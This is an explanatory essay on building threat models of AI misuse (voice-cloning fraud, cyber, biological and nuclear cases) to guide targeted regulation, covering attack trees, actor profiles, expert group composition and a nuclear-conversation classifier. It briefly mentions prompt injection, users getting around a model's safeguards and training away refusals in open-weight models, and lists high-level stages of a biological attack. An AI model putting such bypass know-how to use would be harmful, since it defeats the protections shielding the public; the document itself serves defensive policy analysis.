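# Threat modelling of AI misuse as a basis for targeted regulation

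## What a threat model of AI misuse is, and why regulators want one

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause which harm, by what steps and against what defences. Security engineers have used them since at least the 1990s to decide where protection is worthwhile. Governments and AI developers now create them for advanced AI systems, whose general abilities criminals can use as easily as anyone else.

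In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) worked through the ways a thief could get into an office safe. The thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be badly installed. To learn the combination, the thief can find it written down or get it from the owner by eavesdropping, threats or a bribe. Schneier gave each route an invented price. The cheapest route that needs no special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the employer raises that person's pay so that only a bribe of $80,000 would be tempting, the thief's cheapest option becomes hiring thugs to make threats, at $60,000. The raise therefore makes bribery $60,000 more expensive but adds only $40,000 to the price of getting into the safe, which the employer can work out only by comparing the different routes.

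This example contains all the parts of a threat model. The thief is the threat actor, the person or group who intends the harm, and a useful description of the actor covers skill, resources and motive. The safe is the target, and the loss of its contents is the harm. The pathway is the sequence of steps that leads from the thief's intention to that loss. The steel, the lock and the well-paid employee are mitigations, which are measures that lower the likelihood or severity of a harm. The model changes with the actor. Schneier observed that bored graduate students will not usually resort to blackmail, whereas organised criminals will risk prison and terrorists may be willing to die.

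AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or group that intends harm. It excludes accidents and other harms that nobody intends. Fraud with a cloned voice is one example of misuse. The threat actor is a fraudster, and the target is a clerk who can move a company's money. In the pathway to harm, the fraudster chooses the clerk, phones them in the imitated voice of a superior, and gets them to make a transfer that nobody can reverse. The AI system matters at one step, the imitation of the voice. The defences include any safeguards the developer has built in to make the system refuse such work, but also the clerk's suspicion and a bank rule that staff must ring back before they release a large sum.

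The cases that developers most often model are graver. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks among them. Developers publish fairly little detail about these cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one company's safety framework, which divides the path to a biological or chemical weapon into planning, circumvention, materials and methods. The framework credits outside experts at RAND, the US standards institute NIST and two other bodies with helping to identify these steps. The reviewers commended the company for publishing this much but gave it only half marks on the item, partly because the result read more like a set of places to intervene than a causal path. The complaint is fair, because a set of headings does not show a regulator which steps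 must come before others, and without that order it is hard to see which step an attacker could bypass.

### Origins in computer security

Four questions summarise threat modelling, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* puts them at the centre of the practice. They ask what the team is building, how it might fail or be attacked, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough. According to Tufts University, Adam Shostack introduced the questions in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. A group of practitioners and researchers adopted them when they wrote the Manifesto in 2020.

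Schneier's analysis of the safe is an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. Where the tree splits, the attacker's cost is that of the cheapest branch if any one is enough, or the sum of the branches' costs if all are needed.

STRIDE is a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg wrote for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products* (1999). Its six letters stand for spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiability (a user can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each category has its own set of mitigations, though Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says the categories overlap a good deal.

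Kohnfelder and Garg also remarked that a sophisticated attack has several steps, and that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link. Anyone who wants to prevent misuse looks instead for the weakest link in the attack, called a bottleneck. Most attempts must pass this step and many fail at it, so blocking it lowers the risk most.

Threat modelling does not transfer entirely smoothly from computer security to AI misuse, because "AI threat modelling" has two meanings. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) separates techniques by their "effect on model" from techniques by their "effect on world". In the first sense, the AI system is the victim. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine applies the four questions in this sense, and its main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker words the input to make a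 chatbot break its rules. Security teams already have a public catalogue of such attacks, MITRE ATLAS. The second sense, in which the AI system is the attacker's tool and the victim is somebody else, is the one that matters for misuse.

The difference matters in practice. In ordinary security work, the people who answer the four questions own the system under attack and can redesign it. In a misuse case, the AI developer owns the tool, but the harm falls on a bank, a hospital or the public, and people with no connection to the developer control many of the best defences. A checklist of ways to break an AI system is also little help in identifying misuse, because a fraudster can generate a voice for a phone call without breaking anything in the system. The two senses overlap when a person has to get past an AI system's safeguards before misusing it, as is often the case. An attack on the system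 can then be one step in an attack that uses it.

### Risk lists, capability tests and risk models

People often present other kinds of work as threat models, or use them in place of one. The most common is a list of risks. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has more than 1,700 entries by Zhang's count, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of them overlap. Such a list helps people check that they haven't forgotten a whole class of harm. But an entry such as "AI-assisted fraud" doesn't specify an actor, a sequence of events or any defences, so it gives no basis for deciding what to do.

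A capability test measures what an AI system can do under conditions that the tester chooses. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk itself. They treat a test score as an input to an estimate of harm, and say that an analysis that stops at the score tends to miss how threat actors behave, whom they target and how the harm comes about. Zhang criticises developers for routinely leaving the actor implicit or describing it inconsistently. This matters because an AI system that brings a novice up to the level of a trained student may offer nothing to a state laboratory, and a score alone doesn't show which of the two a regulator should worry about.

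A risk model is a threat model with estimates of likelihood and severity attached to its steps. Where there are too few records of past attacks to base these estimates on, they have to come largely from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining numerical judgements from experts. Touzet and colleagues use the terms differently. They define risk modelling as building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm, and they class threat modelling as the branch of it in which an adversary intends the harm. The difference is mostly one of wording, since on either usage somebody has to set out the steps before anybody can estimate the numbers. It is convenient to have separate terms for the account of the steps and the account with numbers.

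The baseline is the risk that would exist without the AI system. Uplift is how much the AI system increases a threat actor's chance of success, speed or scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its models of cyber and biological misuse on separating the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds. Without this separation, a regulator could blame an AI system for every fraud in which the fraudster used one.

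### The case for targeted rules

Legislators have so far relied mostly on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetical steps). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting requirement at 10^26, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which discusses both figures, treats such thresholds as imperfect proxies because they are based on what regulators can measure, even when the risk itself can't be measured. By default, it advises matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to discourage misuse of particular abilities, the natural choice is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which set mitigations apply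 once tests show that a model has reached it.

A general trigger can miss harmful uses of AI while catching harmless ones, as Puri (2026) shows in *Small models, big threats*. Puri took historical cases of disinformation, tailored phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, broke each campaign into the text, images and audio that an attacker would have to generate, and measured the computation each piece required. Ten older data-centre chips, which anyone could buy second-hand for some thousands of dollars, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri also measured ordinary tasks, including protein structure prediction and the transcription of calls to customer centres, and found that each needed more computation than any of the campaigns. A limit on computation low enough to stop voice-cloning fraud would therefore also stop biomedical laboratories from predicting protein structures.

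Puri's simulations assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out the campaigns, which Puri admits is not fully proven. The campaigns are also frauds and propaganda, not the weapons that most worry legislators. Still, the point about proxies does not depend on these details. A trigger based on general ability has a similar defect, since a system trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field and score poorly on general tests, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges. Broad categories are no better. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models (models whose parameters anyone may download) on the Hugging Face platform were about 400 times larger than others. One rule for all ten would be too heavy for the smallest or too light for the largest.

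A threat model lets a regulator target the dangerous step. In the voice-cloning case, that might mean requiring banks to ring back before a large transfer, which would not affect people who use synthetic speech for audiobooks or for disabled speakers. Puri suggests the same approach for biological threats. Even if a language model could supply the structure of a virus, the actor would still need a laboratory to make it, so officials could identify the materials that such attacks require and guard those. Puri concedes that finding the right points to guard would be a formidable job. But regulating without finding them would resemble a mistake Schneier described, in which people worried about the length of their encryption keys while an attacker could simply record their keystrokes.

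Threat modelling sometimes shows that people are worried about the wrong step in a misuse. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop in which experts took the malicious actor's side and tried to plan a misuse of a single AI technology in a single scenario. Public discussion at the time focused on the danger that AI-enabled biological tools would help people design worse pathogens. The groups found that the capabilities they examined were not much use for that, and that using them made the plan slower and more complicated than simpler alternatives. One workshop proves nothing about biological AI tools in general, but it suggests how a rule based on the common assumption could have burdened a technology that barely affected the danger, at least in that scenario.

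There are still good reasons to keep a general threshold. The most practical is that a developer can estimate training computation before training begins, whereas test results exist only once there is a model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds on this ground, because serious harm or theft of the model could come before anybody had measured what it could do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds the deeper worry that the dangerous uses of a general-purpose system are hard to foresee, and that a rule for one known pathway does nothing about a pathway nobody has thought of. These objections count against replacing general thresholds with threat models, but not against using both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds for computation, capability and risk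 have different functions and cannot replace one another. The more defensible position is probably that of *Beyond Training* (2026), which keeps training computation as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. A threat model can then help regulators decide what duties should follow and who should bear them.

Two difficulties complicate this use of threat models. First, a threat model precise enough to guide a regulator may also guide an attacker, which makes it an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Ee and colleagues urged the owners of any database of AI-enabled attack methods to consider limiting public access. A more graduated option is tiered disclosure, which gives each audience a level of detail suited to its need and trustworthiness. Second, experts have not agreed on how to build a threat model or how to test its completeness, the degree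 to which a set of threat models covers the serious pathways. Computer security never settled on one method either. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) counted more than 30 methods in a single family of diagrams. For AI, Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling, although the European Union's Code of Practice already calls on developers to use it.

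## Choosing who takes part

A group can put into a threat model only what its members know, and nobody knows a whole pathway. In the voice-cloning fraud, an engineer can judge how convincing the imitation is, but only the bank's staff know whether clerks actually ring back before a large transfer. Whoever convenes the group has to find people who together know every step, and decide who writes the threat model and who checks it.

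### What each participant knows

Domain scientists know which steps are hard. Causing harm with biology takes physical work, and *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, lists the obstacles: getting materials, equipment and protocols, and coping with the constraints of a laboratory. A virologist who has trained students has seen where beginners fail, and much of that knowledge isn't in textbooks.

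A virologist tends to imagine a competent person who wants the experiment to work. People who study real attackers know what those attackers wanted, what they could afford and when they gave up. CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits concerned with technology and civil rights, made this point in their comments on a 2024 draft of US government guidance on misuse. Whether anybody misuses a model depends on matters outside virology: which malicious people can get access to it, what they want, and what equipment and knowledge they already have.

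People who defend likely targets know what barriers attackers already face. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), physical barriers and mature security arrangements substantially reduce the risk that AI adds to nuclear materials and facilities. A threat-modelling group with no one from nuclear security could easily mistake a chatbot's good answer about physics for major progress towards a weapon. Defenders can also act on what they learn. According to SecureBio, when the AI company Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software weaknesses, they had time to identify exposed systems and strengthen them.

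AI evaluators know what a system can do and how a test score can mislead. SecureBio combines several biological tests into one index. Some newer models score lower on it than older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. An outsider might mistake the lower score for a loss of ability, but an evaluator would ask what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

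Developers see how people use their systems, and they know which safeguards they could build. Regulators know what a rule can require and of whom. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can request that a model's provider apply mitigations or restrict the model's availability. An official who works with that article would quickly notice that it gives the Commission no power over a bank, even one well placed to stop a fraud.

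Intelligence staff may know of attempts that never became public, and police officers know what gave past offenders away. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

Social scientists know how people behave around an attack. CDT and Data & Society suggest including social psychologists and behavioural economists, who study why deception works, for misuse that relies on it, and epidemiologists for chemical and biological misuse. People who would bear the harm know who is hurt by the misuse and sometimes by the remedy. For example, sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, and automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ+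 people. If the tools for detecting abusive images have the same fault, they will fail some of the people who most need them, and an engineer who looks only at average accuracy won't see it. The two organisations argue from examples, which are enough to show what a purely technical group could miss. Comparing threat models built with and without such participants would provide better evidence.

### Who builds the threat model and who checks it

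In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts spent much of their discussion of governance on these roles. The experts noted that useful estimates need both deep knowledge of a domain and a good enough understanding of AI development, but that few people have the first and fewer have both. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread. Until it does, a convener will usually have to pair a specialist with somebody who can explain what the AI system changes at each step, and allow time for the two to understand each other.

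Some workshop participants argued that developers should be responsible for producing at least the first risk model, which outside evaluators should then validate, challenge or extend using their own information. There are good reasons for this, since the developer has the usage records and test results, and it seems fair that the company which creates a risk should pay for the first analysis of it. But whoever writes the first draft also chooses the pathways, so outside evaluators could end up only checking the developer's analysis of pathways they would not have chosen themselves. SecureBio describes a similar problem in testing, where companies often set the scope of outside evaluations themselves and nothing requires them to act on the findings. (SecureBio carries out such evaluations and would gain from a requirement, but its complaint is easy to believe.) The proposal to let outside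 evaluators extend the model is therefore important, and it should include adding pathways the developer left out.

Jackson and colleagues also report what they call an obvious caveat from the workshop, that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it has provided services. In practice the field is small and the roles overlap. In its review of 2025, SecureBio described building benchmarks, supplying mitigation tools that fit into working safety pipelines, and briefing national security and export-control officials. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test through a fund for safety research, according to *Latest from the FMF*. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, after an earlier award from the US government.

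None of this is evidence that SecureBio's results are biased. But if the AI Office one day relied on SecureBio's judgement of a model whose safeguards include SecureBio's own tools, SecureBio would be assessing its own work, which the workshop wanted to rule out. With so few qualified organisations, a ban on ever working for both sides might leave nobody to do the audits. A narrower rule against auditing a model they helped to make safe would be easier to follow. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research, which would at least stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

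Working repeatedly for a regulator creates a milder problem. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, supported the AI Office in preparing the EU's Code of Practice and now develops risk models to help enforce the AI Act. No developer is paying it for favourable findings, but a firm that helped to prepare the Code is probably less likely than an outsider to report that the Code's categories were badly drawn. One remedy is to pay for an outside review. A British procurement notice, Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, records a contract of about £64,000 for that purpose.

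### Arrangements in practice

The most concrete result so far comes from a very small group. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming the company's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw harmful answers out of them. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations automatically.

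The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could show the other everything. According to Anthropic, this was a harder problem than the technical work. To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, ran the classifier on them, and sent the results to the agency to check against the right answers. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

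Those three figures can all be true only if roughly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real traffic. The claim of no false alarms therefore depends on the harmless quarter of a fairly small test set, and it did not hold in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know that it was running. These results are reasonable evidence that the classifier works, but nearly all of them come from the company that built it.

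A partnership between two parties depends on their staying on good terms. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy then began reviewing all its existing contracts with the company. The dispute had nothing to do with the classifier. Anthropic had said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it, which gives the work some chance of continuing if the partnership ends.

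The European Union has hired its experts instead. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help in assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk, and their contractors hold risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office. The lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. The consortium will produce threat models, thresholds and tests over three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), an announcement by FAR.AI staff. SecureBio assesses biological threats for the consortium and SaferAI contributes risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI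 for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on the weapons threats, and Equistamp for building the tests.

This arrangement gives the regulator a threat model that no developer drafted, which avoids the problem of the developer's list. The drawback of dividing the work into lots is that sociotechnical risks, which concern how technology and society interact, are in a separate lot, assigned to Technopolis. CDT and Data & Society argued that even weapons and cyberattacks can't be understood without considering the people who attempt them and the forces that motivate them. If they are right, the AI Office itself will have to pass that knowledge from one set of contractors to the other.

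The developers' own forum is the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*. It aims to build a shared understanding of biological threat models, tests and mitigations. It draws heavily on member companies' staff and consults outside virologists, microbiologists, bioengineers and specialists in pandemic preparedness. The Forum's *Publications* page lists briefs on types of biological safety test (December 2024), reporting test results (March 2025), thresholds (May 2025) and mitigations (July 2025). The latest brief, from July 2026, sets out preliminary risks from AI agents that operate biological tools and, judging by the titles, is the closest to a threat model. The members may have written fuller threat models and withheld them, since the Forum publishes on this subject only after domain experts have reviewed the material for hazards. Outsiders can't tell whether they have, which is a weakness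 in any body whose members are the companies under scrutiny.

### A small cleared group or a broad one

A small group of people with security clearance suits nuclear threats unusually well, because governments hold most of the relevant knowledge and have good reason to keep it secret. Fewer people see the dangerous details, specialists can discuss them without censoring themselves, and the work avoids the delays of a large committee. Such a group is less suited to voice-cloning fraud, where there is little to hide and the people who know most are bank staff and victims.

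A small group also has trouble persuading others. Jackson and colleagues report the workshop's view that a specialised body may be more useful operationally but may struggle to win trust, or even to get the information it needs. A fast decision is also less useful if nobody can explain it afterwards. When Anthropic released a later model called Fable to the public, US officials raised concerns in informal talks that users could get around its safeguards. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions.

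Including a wide range of participants also carries risks. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws together independently built models, but noted that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI developers would also have a motive to prefer low estimates. If every interest group in a large body has a veto, the body might well leave the worst pathways out of its threat model to avoid objections.

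The strongest argument for including the public comes from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's earlier replies. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, only some of which involve misuse. They judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and placed the main responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study notes the same split in aviation and nuclear power, where passengers and nearby residents suffer the accidents that engineers and regulators have to prevent. Those industries address this split with binding standards, enforcement and liability, which AI mostly lacks.

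The researchers defined responsibility partly as having the skills and resources to address a risk, so the public was bound to be rated low on it. One panellist warned that making affected people responsible would misplace accountability, and that seems right. But people can have a claim to be heard without having a duty to address the risk. If a threat model omits a pathway, the people exposed to it suffer the consequences. The study's panel consisted of experts, who rated the public's vulnerability on its behalf.

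The choice of participants can also affect who is given the work of reducing the risks. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held two virtual meetings in 2025, with further consultations, between AI specialists and people who protect nuclear materials. The resulting report concluded that this work would fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. That may be true, since that community controls the materials, and states that run nuclear security would also be among the MIT panel's responsible parties. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped to organise the discussions. Because the conclusion leaves most of the work to others, it should also be reviewed by a group that AI developers did not help to convene.

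For most kinds of misuse, it is sensible to divide the questions between two groups. A few cleared specialists can work out the sensitive steps of a pathway. A much wider group can decide which harms deserve a threat model, who would suffer them, and whether a proposed mitigation would hurt the wrong people, because none of that requires seeing the sensitive steps.

### How a badly chosen group shows

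The clearest sign that the group is too narrow is that every pathway runs through one profession's field. Virologists working alone may produce a threat model in which all the difficulty is in the laboratory work and the attacker never has to buy anything, recruit anyone or avoid the police. Developers working alone might make every mitigation a refusal or a classifier inside the model. Evaluators tend to add a step wherever they already have a test. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay raised this problem, asking how anyone would show that a higher score on its index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, rather than better at passing tests.

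The same question applies to the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held. They describe its participants as spanning AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. That list leaves out policing, the public and biology, although the paper covers biological weapons. Many of the paper's examples concern cyberattacks. That may be because cybersecurity has better data, but a convener who saw the same tilt in a threat model ought to check whether the choice of participants explains it before relying on the model.

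As a quick check, the group can ask of each step in the pathway whether anyone present has done it, tried to stop it or studied people who have. If nobody has, the step is a guess, and the group should either find someone who knows or mark the step as a guess. The check also works on steps that look unnecessary, since only people who know the simpler alternatives can tell, as the violet-teaming groups did, that an AI tool slows a plan down.

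## Setting the scope and tracing the path from actor to harm

Once a group has its members, it must agree which dangers to examine before it can trace how an attacker would get from intention to result. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives detailed advice on both steps. It is the second draft of a voluntary guide, better known as NIST AI 800-1, for developers of large general-purpose models that people could use to cause serious harm. Comments on the draft closed in March 2025, and Werner's update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still described the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025.

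The Institute asks developers to write threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile identifies the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model's abilities matter to each task, and the potential harm. The developer should also explain why the set of profiles is broad enough and plan how to add new ones. The task-by-task entry is the most useful, because the developer must mark the tasks where the model changes nothing. In the voice-cloning fraud, a model can imitate the clerk's superior, but it can't supply a bank account that the fraudster can empty before anyone notices.

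### Deciding what to include

Some developers would struggle to tell whether the guide applied to them. In comments published under the same title as the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues counted at least 180 released models of roughly the size in the official definition. The definition did not make clear how well a model must perform at dangerous tasks to qualify. The commenters suggested listing clear inclusions, such as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and clear exclusions, such as models that handle only images.

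The group then has to decide how much harm counts. A high threshold, such as mass deaths, reserves scarce specialists for the cases where a mistake would be worst. A lower one includes harms that are already happening and that leave evidence. The Institute covers both, from biological weapons to sexual images of children. But even a low threshold misses harms that are large only in total if it applies to single events. A hundredfold increase in fraudulent phone calls might be a catastrophe, for example, even though no single call is. For cyber misuse, the Institute suggests asking how much a model would add to the present cost of a whole category of crime, which avoids this problem. Where a law sets its own threshold, the group has to cover at least the harms that meet it.

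Accidents are a harder case. In its comments on the second draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) complained that the advice on threat profiles had only one sentence about unintentional harm. The Center expects accidents to cause a significant share of the harm, because most people who use these models for biology mean well. It may well be right, but accidents probably belong in a separate analysis, because a careful researcher will heed a warning that an attacker would ignore.

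Which actors to include depends partly on whom the AI system would help. States could do the most damage, but many already have expert scientists and specialised facilities. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, argue for taking low-skill actors seriously because they are more likely than capable actors to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from an AI system's help, and can still cause substantial harm. That is a good reason to start with low-skill actors, but a threat model limited to them would miss the trained scientist who lacks only one skill. A developer that wants to include states will need a government's help, since government agencies hold most of the information about them.

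The form of release changes which defences the group can count on. A company that keeps its model closed can watch how people use it, tighten the filters, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Once it publishes the weights (the model's parameters), anyone can copy the model, train away its refusals and run it in private. Zhang stresses that nobody can undo such a release. A threat model for open weights therefore can't rely on filters or monitoring, and the developer can't patch a pathway the group overlooked. Restricted access lies between closed and open release. CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggested early access for software developers in critical fields, much like the access Anthropic later gave to Claude Mythos. For a closed or restricted model, the group also has to consider theft, since stolen weights give the thief everything an open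 release would have.

Open weights also have benefits. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy group, pointed to a US government framework that weighs the extra risks and benefits of open models against those of closed models and other technologies. Regulators need this comparison when they decide about a release, but a threat model covers only the harms.

The group's baseline can be an attacker with no AI or one with whatever is already available. The Institute recommends the second, counting existing models and other digital tools. But if developers compare each release only with the last one, many small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. The available tools also improve quickly. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A sensible precaution is to keep a second baseline fixed at a past date,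 so that the accumulated change stays visible.

The last choice is how far ahead to look. Ackerman and colleagues asked experts to list the tasks in a biological attack that would remain core requirements for at least five years. Ee and colleagues proposed that a US agency reassess AI's effects on the country's most vulnerable critical functions at least every one or two years. These intervals are compatible because the steps of an attack change slowly, while AI's ability to help with them changes fast. Threat modellers can keep the same list of steps for years and reassess how much AI helps with them at each major AI release. Developers of open-weight models have to look further ahead because their models stay in circulation.

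### Describing the actor

Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the safety frameworks that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no threat actors for either weapons or cyberattacks. Several others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms. The AI company Magic was more specific about cyberattacks, describing a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. DeepSeek and other major developers of open-weight models have mostly published nothing of the kind, although they lose all control of their models once they release them.

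Vague labels such as "well-resourced" make tests hard to design. An evaluator has to decide, for example, whether to count a model as capable if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The answer depends on how many attempts the attacker has the time and money to make, which the label doesn't specify.

Zhang proposes to describe every actor by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
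- prior knowledge of the domain
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Each attribute has graded tiers, and developers would fix the actor's profile before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance. Separate attributes help because actors are rarely strong on all of them. A biologist working alone has knowledge but no organisation, while a criminal gang may have money and staff but no knowledge of biology. Zhang points to a similar scheme from the research organisation RAND for theft of model weights, in which one tier is a single person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

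A threat model also needs to include the actor's motive, which is not among the six attributes. The Institute lists motivational barriers to chemical and biological attacks, including fear of getting caught and the belief that such weapons are too difficult to make. An AI system could weaken that belief by making the work look manageable. Ackerman and colleagues similarly argue that access to a model may make a person more confident and so more likely to try. A profile that records only what the actor can do would omit this effect.

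A novice and a funded team need separate pathways because they get stuck in different places. According to Ackerman and colleagues, the danger from a small terrorist cell is that it gets and weaponises any agent at all, while the danger from a state, which starts with far more knowledge, lies in industrial production or new agents. Merging the two into one middling actor would put the bottleneck at a step that neither finds very difficult. The same mitigation also affects innocent users differently depending on which actor it targets. Blocking a novice attacker's questions would inconvenience many students, because innocent beginners may ask identical ones, whereas few innocent people ask what a weapons programme would ask.

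### Tracing forwards and backwards

The group traces a pathway forwards by starting with one actor and asking at each point what that person would do next and what might stop them. The Institute's guidance on chemical and biological misuse largely works this way. It lists motivational barriers, technical barriers such as skills that people learn only by practice, and operational barriers such as access to facilities and suppliers' checks on customers. A model might help a great deal with the technical barriers but little with the operational ones, which could still stop the actor.

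To trace backwards, the group starts with the harm and asks what must have happened just before it. In the fraud, the bank carried out a transfer just before the company's money was gone. A deceived clerk may have ordered it, or the thief may have stolen the clerk's login or had an accomplice in the office. Only the first route needs a cloned voice. Working backwards shows the other routes, including those that involve no AI, while working forwards shows where a particular fraudster would give up. If the backward trace contains a step that no actor in scope could manage alone, the group can test whether the AI system supplies what is missing.

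The Institute's cyber guidance combines the two. It suggests starting from serious outcomes, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, and studying past attacks to see what caused them. Several of the costliest were worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. The group can then ask how a model might make such an outcome more likely. It might automate slow work so that attackers can attack more often, improve their techniques so that more attacks succeed, or enable attacks by people who previously lacked the skill.

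Past cases don't cover every pathway, however. Skilled criminals ignore some targets today because the returns are too low to justify their time, but the Institute notes that cheap automation could make those targets worth attacking. The group should also ask how reliable the AI system would have to be at each step. An attacker who practises on a private copy of a program can fail hundreds of times and keep trying, whereas a single failure against a closely monitored system may raise the alarm.

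### A common vocabulary for the steps

Cybersecurity specialists have shared names for what attackers do. MITRE ATT&CK is a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, which the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents. Defenders use it to imitate known attackers in exercises and to look for gaps in their protection. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Two groups that use these names can compare their threat models step by step. Zhang cautions that both schemes record what attackers have already done, so they are less suitable for a kind of harm that nobody has yet caused.

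Biology has no equivalent, and there have been few attacks to build one from. Ackerman and colleagues, most of them at the consultancy Nemesys Insights, have tried to create a structure for bacterial threats. They drafted an outline and had ten biosecurity experts correct it. The result has nine categories: deciding on a biological weapon, selecting a target, choosing an agent, acquisition, production, weaponisation, delivery and execution, enhancing the attack, and operational security. Below these are 27 elements, 117 tasks, the questions an attacker might ask about each task, and the prompts an evaluator uses to test a model. An evaluator can therefore trace a worrying answer back to the stage it would help with.

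The developers call this a schema rather than the usual "chain" because the experts' comments showed that attackers may return to earlier stages or take alternative routes. For instance, the choice of agent may change the choice of target. The experts also marked each task as essential or just helpful, and noted whether it applied to every attack or only to some. A regulator would most want these labels, since blocking a task that attackers can skip achieves little. But the ordered list of tasks could serve as a blueprint, so Ackerman and colleagues show it only to vetted users.

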